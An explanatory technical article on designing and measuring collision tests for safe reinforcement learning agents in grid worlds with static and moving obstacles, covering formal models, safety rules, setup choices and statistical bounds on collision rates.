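# Testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds with fixed and moving obstacles

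## What a grid-world collision test is

A grid-world collision test is a simulated experiment in which a program that learns by trial and error controls an agent on a map of square cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and tries to reach a goal cell without hitting static obstacles, which stay in one cell, or dynamic obstacles, which move while the agent does. The experimenter records how often the agent reaches the goal, how many steps it needs and how often it collides. A collision normally means that the agent and an obstacle occupy the same cell, though the exact definition varies between tests. Researchers run these tests to compare methods of safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that tries to keep a learning agent from doing damage while it pursues its task.

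In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical score called the reward. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as moving left or staying put, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward. A typical grid gives a large positive reward at the goal and a small negative reward at every step, which encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly. Some papers use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. An episode is one attempt, lasting from the start until the agent reaches the goal, has a terminal collision or reaches the step limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes, often thousands, until the total reward per episode stops rising. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and collides often, so safety during training is a separate issue from the safety of the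 trained agent.

Many tests also make some of the agent's moves random. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) uses grids in which 5% of moves take the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. Such a move, called a slip, can cause a collision even when the agent follows a flawless policy.

Researchers use grid worlds because the experiments need little computing power and are easy to repeat, even though a grid poorly resembles a street or a warehouse. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) ran all their experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* on one server processor with 32 GB of memory. Experimenters can also reset the same layout for every episode and test every method on it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) add in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that a grid leaves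 few confounding factors and works as a minimal check, because a method that fails there is unlikely to behave safely in a harder environment.

Some grids are small enough to analyse completely, depending on what moves in them. In one task from Carr and colleagues, the agent flees a faster robot on a 6-by-6 grid. The task has 4,232 distinct situations, and a computer can work through them all. The moving-obstacle grid of Jeddi and colleagues has 256 cells and eight obstacles. If obstacles may share a cell, the agent and the obstacles can be arranged in 256⁹ ways, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many to enumerate.

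### The formal models

Researchers describe the basic set-up as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in which the agent knows the current state. An MDP is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

(S, A, P, R, ρ)

S is the set of states. A state includes everything about the grid that affects what happens next: the agent's cell and, if obstacles move, their cells too. A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, including through a slip. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and ρ gives the probability of starting in each state. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

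A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and "expected" means the average over very many episodes. Many authors also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, but the example below leaves it out.

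A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with a separate account for safety. Up to the choice of letters, Jeddi and colleagues define it as

(S, A, P, c, d, s₀, d₀)

Here c(s, a) is the ordinary cost of acting, which takes the place of the reward, d(s) is the safety cost of being in state s, s₀ is the starting state and d₀ is a limit. The agent must minimise the expected total of c while keeping the expected total of d at or below d₀. In their grids, each step adds 1 to the total of c and each collision adds 1 to the total of d, so d₀ is the maximum expected number of collisions per episode. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the model with any number of safety costs, each with its own limit.

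Both models assume that the agent knows the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. In matching letters, the definition that Carr and colleagues use is

(S, A, P, R, ρ, Z, O)

Z is the set of observations the agent can receive, and O(z | s) is the probability of receiving observation z when the true state is s. An agent that sees only the block of cells around it, its observation window, gets the same observation whether a moving obstacle is just outside the window or at the far end of the grid. The latest observation is then not enough to act on, so the agent has to use its history, for instance by keeping a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

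A POMDP with a safety cost and a limit on that cost is a constrained POMDP. This describes the moving-obstacle test of Jeddi and colleagues better than the CMDP they use throughout, because the agent in that test sees only a window of 5 by 8 cells, 40 of the grid's 256.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The literature does not agree on what a safe agent is. Gu and colleagues list five definitions, among them never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, acting in accordance with human desires, and being able to return to every state already visited. Collision tests are narrower, and there the word has three meanings in practice: collisions carry a penalty, collisions have a budget, or collisions must never happen. They correspond to the three routes to safety that Carr and colleagues distinguish, which are to engineer the reward, to add a second cost, and to block unsafe actions while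 the agent runs. (A component that does the blocking is a shield.)

Under a penalty, each collision subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. Speed counts toward the same reward, so the agent may accept collisions to finish faster, and the size of the penalty set by the designer determines when doing so increases its reward.

A collision budget counts collisions separately from reward and limits their average total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes this kind of constraint from constraints that must hold with probability 1, which usually give more safety and less reward. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety in three levels. The lowest level includes penalties and limits on expected total cost, which only encourage the agent to respect the constraint. Constraints at the middle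 level hold with a stated probability, and those at the top level always hold.

A prohibition should come first. Carr and colleagues require the policy to have probability 0 of ever entering a set of states to avoid. For most of their tasks, they also require probability 1 of eventually reaching the goal, which matters because an agent that stays in a safe corner forever also has no collisions. The prohibition must cover more than the obstacle cells. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that some states are not failures yet but lead to failure whatever the controller does. For example, an agent at the end of a dead-end corridor with an obstacle closing in can't avoid a collision, so the prohibition has to keep it out of the corridor.

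Jeddi and colleagues used a budget of 5 in a grid with static obstacles, so an agent that hits five obstacles on every trip counts as safe in their test, whereas Carr and colleagues count a single hit as a violation.

### One choice of route under three rules

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. The short route to the goal takes 6 steps, 4 of them beside a hazard. The detour takes 10 steps, with no hazard nearby. The agent slips on 5% of its steps, and each slip is equally likely to go in any of four directions. From a cell beside the hazard, only one of those directions leads into it, so each step there has a collision chance of 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

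The example makes three simplifying assumptions. The agent always advances to the next cell of its route, so a slip neither delays it nor pushes it off course. A collision is recorded but does not end the episode; Jeddi and colleagues likewise let their agent pass through obstacles. Slips on the detour do no harm.

With these numbers, an agent taking the short route can expect 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05 collisions per trip, or one every twenty trips on average, and saves 4 steps. Whether a safe agent should take that route depends entirely on the rule.

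If each step carries a penalty of 1 and a collision carries a penalty of p, the average total penalty is 6 + 0.05p for the short route and 10 for the detour. The short route is better when p is below 80, the detour is better when p is above 80, and the two tie at exactly 80. As p rises past 80, the optimal behaviour therefore switches abruptly from always taking the short route to never taking it. The designer can't tell from the grid's layout whether p should be above or below 80. In one of their tasks, Carr and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a move and 1,000 for a trap. With those values, the short route's average total is 56, so the agent takes the detour. With a collision penalty of 1, the average is 6.05, so the agent takes the short route past the hazard every time.

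A high enough penalty thus produces the same behaviour as a prohibition. Massiani and colleagues prove a general result: at or above some finite penalty, the optimal controller is always safe and performs as well as any safe controller can. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning a world without slips, but the result holds in the example despite the slips because the detour carries no risk. Where every route carries some risk, raising the penalty can make collisions rarer but cannot eliminate them. They also acknowledge that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that a very large one can hamper the agent's exploration.

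A budget instead limits the agent's expected collisions per episode. With a budget of 0.05, the agent can always take the short route, which uses exactly that much. With a budget of 0.01, it can take the short route only some of the time. If it does so in a fraction q of episodes, the expected number of collisions per episode is 0.05q, which stays within the budget as long as q is at most 0.2. The best policy therefore takes the short route in 20% of episodes and the detour in the other 80%, averaging 9.2 steps.

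The theory of constrained MDPs predicts policies like this one, which gambles on one trip in five. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K constraints on long-run average cost, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a closely related result for discounted totals. For expected total cost, the criterion in the example, *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows that, under some technical conditions, a randomised policy that does not change over time is optimal. The example has one constraint, and the agent needs to randomise in only one state, the fork. Randomising there is equivalent to choosing at random between two deterministic policies in advance, an equivalence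 that *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also uses for constrained POMDPs. A penalty cannot single out this mixture, because the agent never takes the detour if the penalty is below 80, always takes it if the penalty is above 80, and does equally well with any mixture if the penalty is exactly 80.

The average also hides that the agent runs the full risk of 0.05 whenever it takes the short route, whatever the budget. Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter kind of budget, which must hold with probability 1 and so limits every episode. A budget of one collision would allow the short route if it applied to the average, since it is twenty times 0.05, but the stricter kind would forbid that route because about one short trip in 1,100 brings two or more collisions.

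A prohibition permits only the detour. The 4 steps saved do not matter, and neither would 400.

| Rule | What the agent does | Average steps | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 80 | Short route always | 6 | 0.05 |
| Penalty above 80 | Detour always | 10 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.05 | Short route always | 6 | 0.05 |
| Budget of 0.01 | Short route in 20% of episodes | 9.2 | 0.01 |
| Prohibition | Detour always | 10 | 0 |

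The zeros in the last column are correct only if slips on the detour are harmless. In an open grid where the agent may slip on any step, two or three slips in a row can carry it into a hazard it was keeping well away from. The probability of entering the hazard is then exactly zero only if walls block the way or the hazard is too far away to reach before the episode ends. Tests that impose a strict prohibition have to be built so that some policy can satisfy it.

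### The four test conditions

What the agent has to learn depends most on the collision rule, whether the obstacles move, and whether the agent sees the whole grid. The last two combine to give four test conditions.

| | Agent observes the full state | Agent observes part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles | The first grid of Jeddi and colleagues, with a picture of the whole map or just the agent's position as input | A maze of traps in Carr and colleagues, where the agent is unsure of its position and observes only whether its cell is a trap or the exit |
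| Dynamic obstacles | The moving-robot tasks of Carr and colleagues, in a comparison where they made everything visible | The same tasks as normally run, and the 16-by-16 grid of Jeddi and colleagues with its window of 5 by 8 cells |

With static obstacles and full observation, the agent's own position is the entire state, and an agent trained on one fixed layout can do well by memorising a route. When obstacles move, no fixed route is reliable, and the agent has to react to where they are now. With a partial view, an agent among static obstacles has a different difficulty, because it may not know which cell it is in. If the obstacles move and the agent sees only a small part of the grid, it has to allow for obstacles that it saw some steps ago and can no longer see.

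To learn which feature causes a problem, an experimenter has to change one at a time. Jeddi and colleagues changed both features between their static and dynamic grids and also raised the collision budget from 1 or 5 to 10, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to obstacle movement alone.

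## Set up the grid, the obstacles and what the agent can see

Besides obstacle movement and visibility, an experimenter has to fix other settings before training starts. Each of them can change the number of collisions even if the method under test stays the same.

### Size, density and layout

A larger grid lengthens the route to the goal, so an agent that explores at random reaches it less often. It also increases the number of possible states. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) published counts for the grid tasks that Carr and colleagues later used, in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. In Evade, the task with the faster robot, going from 6 by 6 to 7 by 7 cells nearly doubles the number of states, from 4,232 to 8,108. The number of belief supports, which are sets of states that remain possible given what the agent has seen and done, grows much faster, from about 10⁸ to 4 × 10¹¹.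 Their program took 142 seconds on the smaller grid and 613 seconds on the larger one to find the belief supports from which the agent can stay safe and still reach the goal. Methods that depend on such a calculation are limited to small grids, so the choice of grid size partly determines which methods can be compared.

If the grid has too few obstacles, the agent will rarely meet one, and if it has too many, there may be no safe route. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses four moving obstacles in a continuous navigation task, a number chosen to be enough for the agent to run into one without making the task too complex.

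The share of occupied cells understates how difficult moving obstacles make a grid. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step, and never diagonally, can be in any of 2k² + 2k + 1 cells after k steps: 5 after one step, 13 after two, 25 after three. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the figure of 25 to explain why its method struggles with moving obstacles, since 25 cells are more than half of each of its grids. Eight obstacles on a 16-by-16 grid occupy 3% of the cells, but two steps later they could be in any of up to 104 cells, or 41%. An agent that avoids every cell an obstacle might reach will soon run out of cells it can enter.

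The layout can be the same in every episode or change between episodes. On a fixed layout, an agent may have few collisions only because it has memorised the map. A random layout forces it to respond to the obstacles it is given, but training takes longer and the results are noisier. A setup can also fall between the two, as in *RIDE* (2020), which has a moving-obstacle task where the goal stays in place and the agent starts in a random cell.

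Randomly placed static obstacles will sometimes wall off the goal, and the agent is not at fault for failing those episodes. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), which tests a simulated robot in a 10-metre square arena, keeps all obstacles out of a 1.5-metre zone around the start and puts the goal at least 4 metres away, so that no episode is lost or won immediately. The experimenter should also test every method on the same sequence of layouts. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions* does this by starting the random number generator from seed 0 and raising the seed by one after each episode.

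### Slips, step limits and the consequences of a collision

In Lava World and Island Navigation, two tasks by Leike and colleagues, each action moves the agent exactly one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall or another impassable object blocks it. Walking right beside a hazard carries no penalty in grids like these, where the agent cannot slip into an unintended cell. Adding slips gives the agent a reason to keep some distance from hazards.

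The kind of slip determines how large a margin the agent needs and on which side. A slip to a random neighbouring cell endangers an agent that is passing a hazard. In the POMDP task Obstacle, the distance of each move is uncertain, so an agent heading toward a trap may overshoot into it. The slip rate also needs a definition, because if the simulator draws the random move from all four directions, including the one the agent chose, an agent with a 5% slip rate goes off course on only 3.75% of its steps.

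The step limit determines whether the agent has time to wait for a patrol to pass, or take a long detour, and still reach the goal. In the task Refuel, Carr and colleagues found that very short episodes favoured the agent without a shield, because it risked running out of battery on the way to the goal. If collisions do not end the episode, a longer limit also gives the agent more time to collide with obstacles.

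In MiniGrid, a widely used library of small grid tasks, the limit enters the reward directly. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for reaching the goal:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit)

Larger MiniGrid tasks have higher step limits. *Locally Constrained Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, uses a limit of 4 × (grid size)² in a MiniGrid-based task, which is 100 steps for a 5-by-5 grid and 1,024 for a 16-by-16 grid. An agent that needs 20 steps would score 0.82 under the lower limit and 0.98 under the higher one, so average rewards from grids of different sizes are not comparable. The number of steps is a better measure of speed.

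If a collision ends the episode, each episode has at most one, so the average number of collisions per episode equals the probability of colliding. If the agent can carry on, it may collide several times in an episode, and experimenters also have to decide whether the obstacle blocks its way. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with simulated robot bodies, penalizes the agent for touching solid hazards and for being near hazards it can pass through. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), training restarts from a safe state whenever the agent reaches an unsafe one.

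Ending the episode when the agent collides can also make collisions attractive. In Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Their descriptions of Lava World and Island Navigation mention no separate penalty for lava or water, but they refer readers to the code for the full specification. If there were no such penalty, an agent in Island Navigation, where water ends the episode, would score −3 by walking into the water on its third step and −100 by wandering for the full 100 steps, so until it found the goal, walking into the water would be the best option it knew of.

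MiniGrid's Dynamic-Obstacles has the opposite problem. According to the task's documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode, and running out of time scores 0. If a successful crossing earns about 0.9, an agent that succeeds with probability p and otherwise collides expects 0.9p − (1 − p) per attempt, which is positive only if p is above 0.53. A half-trained agent that would collide in more than 47% of its crossings therefore scores better by turning on the spot until time runs out, provided that obstacles can't run into it there. It would then have no collisions even though it hasn't learned to avoid them.

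The penalty for waiting also matters. In the code of *mapf gym cap*, a grid for several robots, the penalty is 0.5 for standing still, 0.3 for any other action and 2 for a collision. Four steps of waiting are therefore penalized as much as one collision, even though waiting is often the safest action in this setting. Some tests have no wait action, though the agent may be able to stay in place by walking into a wall.

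### How the obstacles move

Each move of an obstacle on a random walk is independent of the previous one, so the agent cannot predict it and can stay safe only by keeping its distance. If obstacles move at most one cell per step, the agent can safely stay put for one step when the nearest obstacle is at least two cells away, and can safely step toward it when it is at least three cells away. *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization* (2024) describes the obstacles in Dynamic-Obstacles as moving randomly. The Farama Foundation doesn't say on its page how they move or whether they move before the agent, so anyone repeating the test has to read the code.

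A patrolling obstacle follows a set route, so an agent benefits from learning its timing. If the patrol also starts from the same cell and moves at the same constant speed each time, every episode unfolds identically and the agent can memorise a timed route, as it would a path between static obstacles. The task Avoid prevents this by making the speed of its patrolling robots uncertain. Obstacles can also appear and disappear without moving. In *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods* (2026), each dynamic obstacle blocks its cells between an appearance time and a disappearance time, which may be fixed or drawn at random.

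A pursuer heads for the agent, so the agent can't stay safe by avoiding the pursuer's usual path. If the pursuer is also faster, it will usually catch the agent in an open grid. Evade is solvable because it has a safe area that only the agent can enter. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions* instead keeps its obstacles slow relative to the agent, so that escape is always possible. Intercept, from the same set as Evade, reverses the roles because the agent has to meet a robot before the robot leaves the grid. Contact is the goal, so a count of contacts would measure success.

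Results from one kind of obstacle movement may not carry over to another. *DynaBARN* (Nair, Jiang and colleagues), a navigation benchmark for ground robots, criticises existing benchmarks for using a single movement method, which limits how robust the tested system is to obstacles with other speeds and paths. The same objection applies to a grid world whose obstacles all follow random walks.

### Who moves first

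Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of a narrow corridor and moves right, while an obstacle in cell 4 moves left. If both move at once, they swap cells. They have passed through each other, but the simulator will not record a collision if it only checks whether they share a cell.

When an agent and an obstacle approach head-on at one cell per step, the distance between them shrinks by two cells each step. They end up in the same cell if the starting distance is even and swap cells if it is odd. If odd and even distances are equally common, a rule that only counts collisions in the same cell misses half of all head-on collisions. An agent can also learn to walk through oncoming obstacles at odd distances and still get a perfect safety score.

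The repair is to compare positions before and after the step. With aₜ for the agent's cell at step t and oₜ for the obstacle's, a collision occurs if either

aₜ₊₁ = oₜ₊₁

or

aₜ₊₁ = oₜ and oₜ₊₁ = aₜ.

The agent and the obstacle can instead move in turn, with a collision check after each move. This catches the case where they swap cells, but the order then matters when the agent steps into a cell that the obstacle is just leaving. In the table below, the agent always moves from cell 3 to cell 4, and only the same-cell rule applies.

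| Order of moves | Obstacle goes from cell 4 to cell 3 | Obstacle goes from cell 4 to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, check at the end | No collision | No collision |
| Agent first, check after each move | Collision | Collision |
| Obstacle first, check after each move | Collision | No collision |

Moving the agent and obstacles in turn, with a single collision check at the end of the step, gives the same results as moving them simultaneously, so a report has to state both the order of moves and when collisions are checked. AIcrowd's *rail env*, the code for a multi-agent railway simulation, executes the agents' moves in a fixed order to prevent deadlocks and let them learn priorities. In MiniGrid, as *RIDE* describes it, a tile holds at most one object and the agent can move forward only onto a free tile. A collision in Dynamic-Obstacles is therefore presumably an attempt to enter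 an occupied tile, which differs from a check at the end of the step.

An obstacle that moves two cells per step can jump over the agent or a wall without landing on the same cell. *Grid or Nodes?* (2026), which has coloured blocks sliding across a room, splits such moves into one-cell sub-steps so that fast blocks bounce off the walls. A collision test can also check for contact after each sub-step.

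### What full observation requires

How much an agent must receive to observe the full state depends on the other choices. With a fixed layout and static obstacles, its own position is enough, and it can learn the right move for each cell without ever seeing an obstacle. (If it has to finish within a step limit, the number of steps left strictly belongs to the state as well, though many tests leave it out.)

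If the layout is randomized each episode, the agent needs to observe the map as well as its own position. Cell 12 may be next to a trap in one episode and in the open in the next, and the agent's position alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. With moving obstacles, the agent also needs their current positions at every step.

Even a picture of the whole grid may not give the agent enough information. Suppose the agent is waiting beside cell 4 of a corridor while a patrolling obstacle stands in cell 3. The agent should wait if the obstacle is moving right, because it will enter cell 4 next, but can go if the obstacle is moving left. The picture is the same in both cases. The experimenter can add the direction of travel to the agent's input, or supply the last two pictures so that the agent can infer it. Two pictures are not enough when the obstacle has paused, as it may when its speed is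 uncertain. An obstacle on a random walk does not pose this problem, because its next move does not depend on its last one. Obstacles on a timetable require a clock in the input, since no number of pictures of an empty cell will show when a randomly scheduled obstacle is due. Even with a clock, the agent cannot predict a random appearance time with certainty.

*Learning from World Feedback* deliberately leaves out the direction in which obstacles are moving. Its robot measures distances all around it with 32 simulated laser beams, and these distances show only where nearby obstacles are.

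If the agent can see only part of the grid, the designer must also choose how far it sees. In Intercept, Junges and colleagues widened the agent's view from a radius of 1 to 2. The world still had 4,705 states, but the number of distinct observations rose from 2,002 to 2,598. The number of belief supports, the sets of possible states the agent has to reason about, fell from 6.4 × 10¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁹.

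An agent can also know where the obstacles are without knowing its own position. In *QMDP-Net*, Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017) gave their agent a map of each randomly generated grid but let it see only the neighbouring cells. Many cells have similar surroundings, so the agent has to narrow down its position as it moves.

### Eight published tests compared

The table compares these choices for two tasks from Leike and colleagues, one from the Farama Foundation and five from the POMDP set, with the settings that Carr and colleagues used.

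| Test | Grid | Obstacles | What the agent observes | Rewards | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava World | At most 10×10 | Static lava; the bridge across it shifts by one cell between training and testing | Whole grid | Goal +50, step −1 | 100 |
| Island Navigation | At most 10×10 | Static water, which ends the episode | Whole grid, plus the distance to the nearest water | Goal +50, step −1 | 100 |
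| Dynamic-Obstacles | 5×5, 6×6, 8×8 or 16×16 | Moving; a collision ends the episode | 7×7 window and the direction it faces | Goal 0.1 to 1 depending on speed, collision −1 | Depends on the version |
| Obstacle | 6×6 | Static traps | Only whether its cell is a trap or the exit | Exit +1,000, trap −1,000, move −1 | 100 |
| Refuel | 6×6, battery of 8 units | One static obstacle on the diagonal; a collision or an empty battery ends the episode | Noisy readings of its position and battery | Goal +10 | 100 |
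| Avoid | 6×6 | Patrolling robots with uncertain speed | Radius 3 | Goal +1,000, caught −1,000, step −1 | 100 |
| Evade | 6×6 | A faster robot to escape from | Radius 2, or the whole grid if it spends a step on scanning | Escape +10 | 350 |
| Intercept | 7×7 | A robot to catch before it leaves | Radius 1, plus a central corridor | Catch +1,000, robot escapes −1,000, move −1 | 100 |

The agent in Dynamic-Obstacles has three actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. It needs two steps to dodge sideways, a turn and a move, whereas the agents in Leike and colleagues' grid worlds can move in any of four directions in one step. In the 16-by-16 version, the Dynamic-Obstacles agent can see at most 49 of the 256 cells.

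The table corrects the grid size of Avoid, which Carr and colleagues list as 100 in their published appendix. That must be a misprint, because a 100-by-100 grid has 10,000 cells and they count only 5,976 states. Junges and colleagues give the same number of states for Avoid on a 6-by-6 grid with a radius of 3.

Some newer tests reuse these tasks, and others vary the obstacles more systematically. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adapts Obstacle, Refuel, Evade and Intercept. *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026) combines full or limited visibility with predictable or random obstacle motion to make four worlds, so the experimenter can change one condition at a time. The gym-gridverse toolkit can be used to build new tests on fully or partially observed grids, and it includes a moving obstacle.

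### What a report must state

A task's name does not fully specify its setup. *RIDE* used a 3-by-3 view in its MiniGrid experiments instead of the documented 7-by-7 view, and *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules* lists seven actions for a task that the Farama Foundation documents with three. Names also vary, since MiniGrid was previously called gym-minigrid, and Griddly's *Spiders* is a port of Dynamic-Obstacles to different software, with a gnome dodging ghosts. The Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation* also lists optional components that randomise actions, resize the view or prevent the agent's death. "Refuel" has had more than one version as well. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020), the agent cannot observe its position at all, while the later version gives it a noisy reading.

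For another group to repeat a test, the report has to include:

- the code, its version, and every optional component or changed default
- the grid's dimensions, and whether they include the outer walls
- the number of static and dynamic obstacles, and the rules for placing them, the agent and the goal
- which parts of the layout change between episodes, with the random seeds for training and for testing
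- the full list of actions, including whether the agent can wait and what happens when it walks into a wall
- the slip rate, and whether a slip can produce the move the agent chose anyway
- how each obstacle chooses its moves, its speed relative to the agent, and what it does at walls and at other obstacles
- who moves first, when the simulator checks for collisions, and whether a swap counts
- what a collision costs, and whether it ends the episode, blocks the agent or lets it pass
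- every other reward, the step limit, and the score for running out of time
- exactly what the agent receives as input at each step: the shape of the window and the agent's place in it, any map or position, directions of travel, and how many past observations

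## Measure how often the agent collides

Two groups that use the same grid and the same agent can still publish different collision figures, because they may be counting different things.

### Collisions per episode and per step

A collision budget limits the expected number of collisions per episode, which is the average count over very many episodes. In the share of episodes with at least one collision, an episode with five collisions counts the same as an episode with one. This share is never larger than the expected number, and the two are equal only if no episode has more than one collision. In the short-route example, 0.05 expected collisions correspond to a share of 1 − 0.9875⁴, or about 4.9% of episodes.

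The two figures are that close only because collisions are rare there. An agent that hits five obstacles in every episode meets a budget of 5, and so does one that hits fifty in one episode out of ten and none in the rest, because both average five collisions per episode. But the first agent collides in 100% of episodes and the second in only 10%. If a single hit would wreck the robot, the second agent is far safer, which the average doesn't show.

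Collisions per step is the total number of collisions divided by the total number of steps, which comes to 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.8%, on the short route. This rate helps when episodes differ in length, but an agent can lower it just by waiting. If the agent waits 14 steps in a safe cell before taking the short route, its rate drops to 0.25%, although the trip is just as dangerous. The result also depends on how the rate is averaged across episodes. If one episode ends in a collision on step 2 and another runs for 100 steps without a collision, dividing all collisions by all steps gives about 1%, whereas averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%.

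### Training and deployment collisions

An agent can collide during training, while it is still learning, or during deployment, after learning has stopped. Carr and colleagues counted safety violations separately for the two phases. Without a shield, their agents averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. The caption describes these figures as violations per episode, but it also states that an episode can have at most one, so they must be totals. If both totals cover the 5,000 episodes mentioned there, the agents had a violation in 63% of episodes while learning and in 20% afterwards. The figures are averages over six tasks, and some violations were probably not collisions, since an empty battery also ends an episode in Refuel.

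The total number of collisions in training also depends on how long training lasts, so it is hard to interpret without the number of episodes. A report of deployment collisions has to state how the trained agent chose its actions, because many algorithms explore by taking random actions and the experimenter may leave this on during the test. Leike and colleagues lowered the share of random actions in one of their algorithms from 100% to 1% during training. At 1%, an agent still takes at least one random action in 18% of 20-step episodes.

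Other algorithms learn a probability for each action. The experimenter can let the agent draw its action from those probabilities or make it always take the most probable one. Gross and Spieker (2024) compared the two in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using a game in which a climber must dodge falling objects. The trained agent's probability of ever being hit was 0 when it always took the most probable action and 1 when it drew its actions from the learned probabilities. The test had no time limit, so the agent was bound to choose even an unlikely bad action eventually.

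### Success and collisions together

A collision rate has to appear next to a success rate, because an agent can avoid collisions by staying in a safe corner, as one did in Avoid. The success rate alone isn't enough either. If two agents each reach the goal in 80% of episodes, one may collide in the remaining 20% while the other runs out of time.

If a collision ends the episode, every episode has one of three outcomes: goal, collision or timeout. If the agent can carry on after a collision, the goal and timeout outcomes each need splitting into episodes with and without collisions. The most useful single figure is probably the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without a collision on the way. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, writes a requirement of this kind as

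P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the agent avoids collisions until it reaches the goal. An agent that stays in a safe cell forever would meet a requirement that only limits the probability of collision to 0.01, but it fails this one because it never reaches the goal. The formula sets no deadline for reaching the goal, so a test with a step limit has to add one.

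Some tests combine success and safety into one score. Leike and colleagues gave each environment a performance function, a score that the agent cannot see. They acknowledge that an agent that stays safe by doing nothing may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Such a score, like a collision penalty, depends on how heavily its designer weighs a collision.

Average trip length can be misleading when experimenters compute it only from successful episodes. An agent that collides often may look fast because the average excludes its longest and most difficult trips, which ended in collisions.

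### What a clean record proves

If an agent collides in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that it completes n independent episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a dangerous agent therefore has a fair chance of passing a short test. An agent that always takes the short route collides in 4.9% of episodes, so it completes 60% of ten-episode tests without a collision, but only 0.7% of hundred-episode tests.

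*SPoRt* (2025) states the resulting guarantee in general form: after N runs without a violation, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for ε gives the upper bound

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3 ÷ n. If the true collision rate were above the bound, a test would show no collisions less than 5% of the time.

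If the agent fails in any trial, the experimenter can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in n independent trials. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) defines this bound as the largest failure rate at which the probability of getting at most the observed number of failures is still at least a chosen small value. The table uses 5% for that value.

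| Test episodes | Upper bound after no collisions | Upper bound after one episode with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Carr and colleagues averaged rewards over 10 evaluation episodes for each point on their learning curves. Ten episodes may be enough to follow a trend in reward, but an agent that collides in a quarter of episodes on average could still complete ten without a collision.

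These bounds require a fixed policy, so they don't apply to training episodes, during which the policy keeps changing. They also require independent episodes. If the layout, starting cells and obstacle movements are always the same, and the agent and grid are deterministic, then all 3,000 test episodes are identical. The bounds also cover only episodes drawn from the same mix of layouts and movements as the test.

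The 95% confidence applies to one agent at a time. If an experimenter computes such bounds for 20 agents, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control* applies the Šidák correction, which sets a stricter error limit for each test to keep the overall error at the chosen level. With 20 independent tests and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each test is about 0.26%. To show that every agent collides in at most 1% of episodes, the experimenter then needs 594 collision-free episodes per agent instead of 299.

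An average number of collisions is harder to bound than a share of episodes, because one very bad episode can contribute a great deal to it. *CORE-RL* (2026) bounds averages such as task completion with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the lowest and highest values that an episode can produce. Applied to collision counts, the inequality puts the true average, with confidence 1 − δ, at no more than

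observed average + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N)

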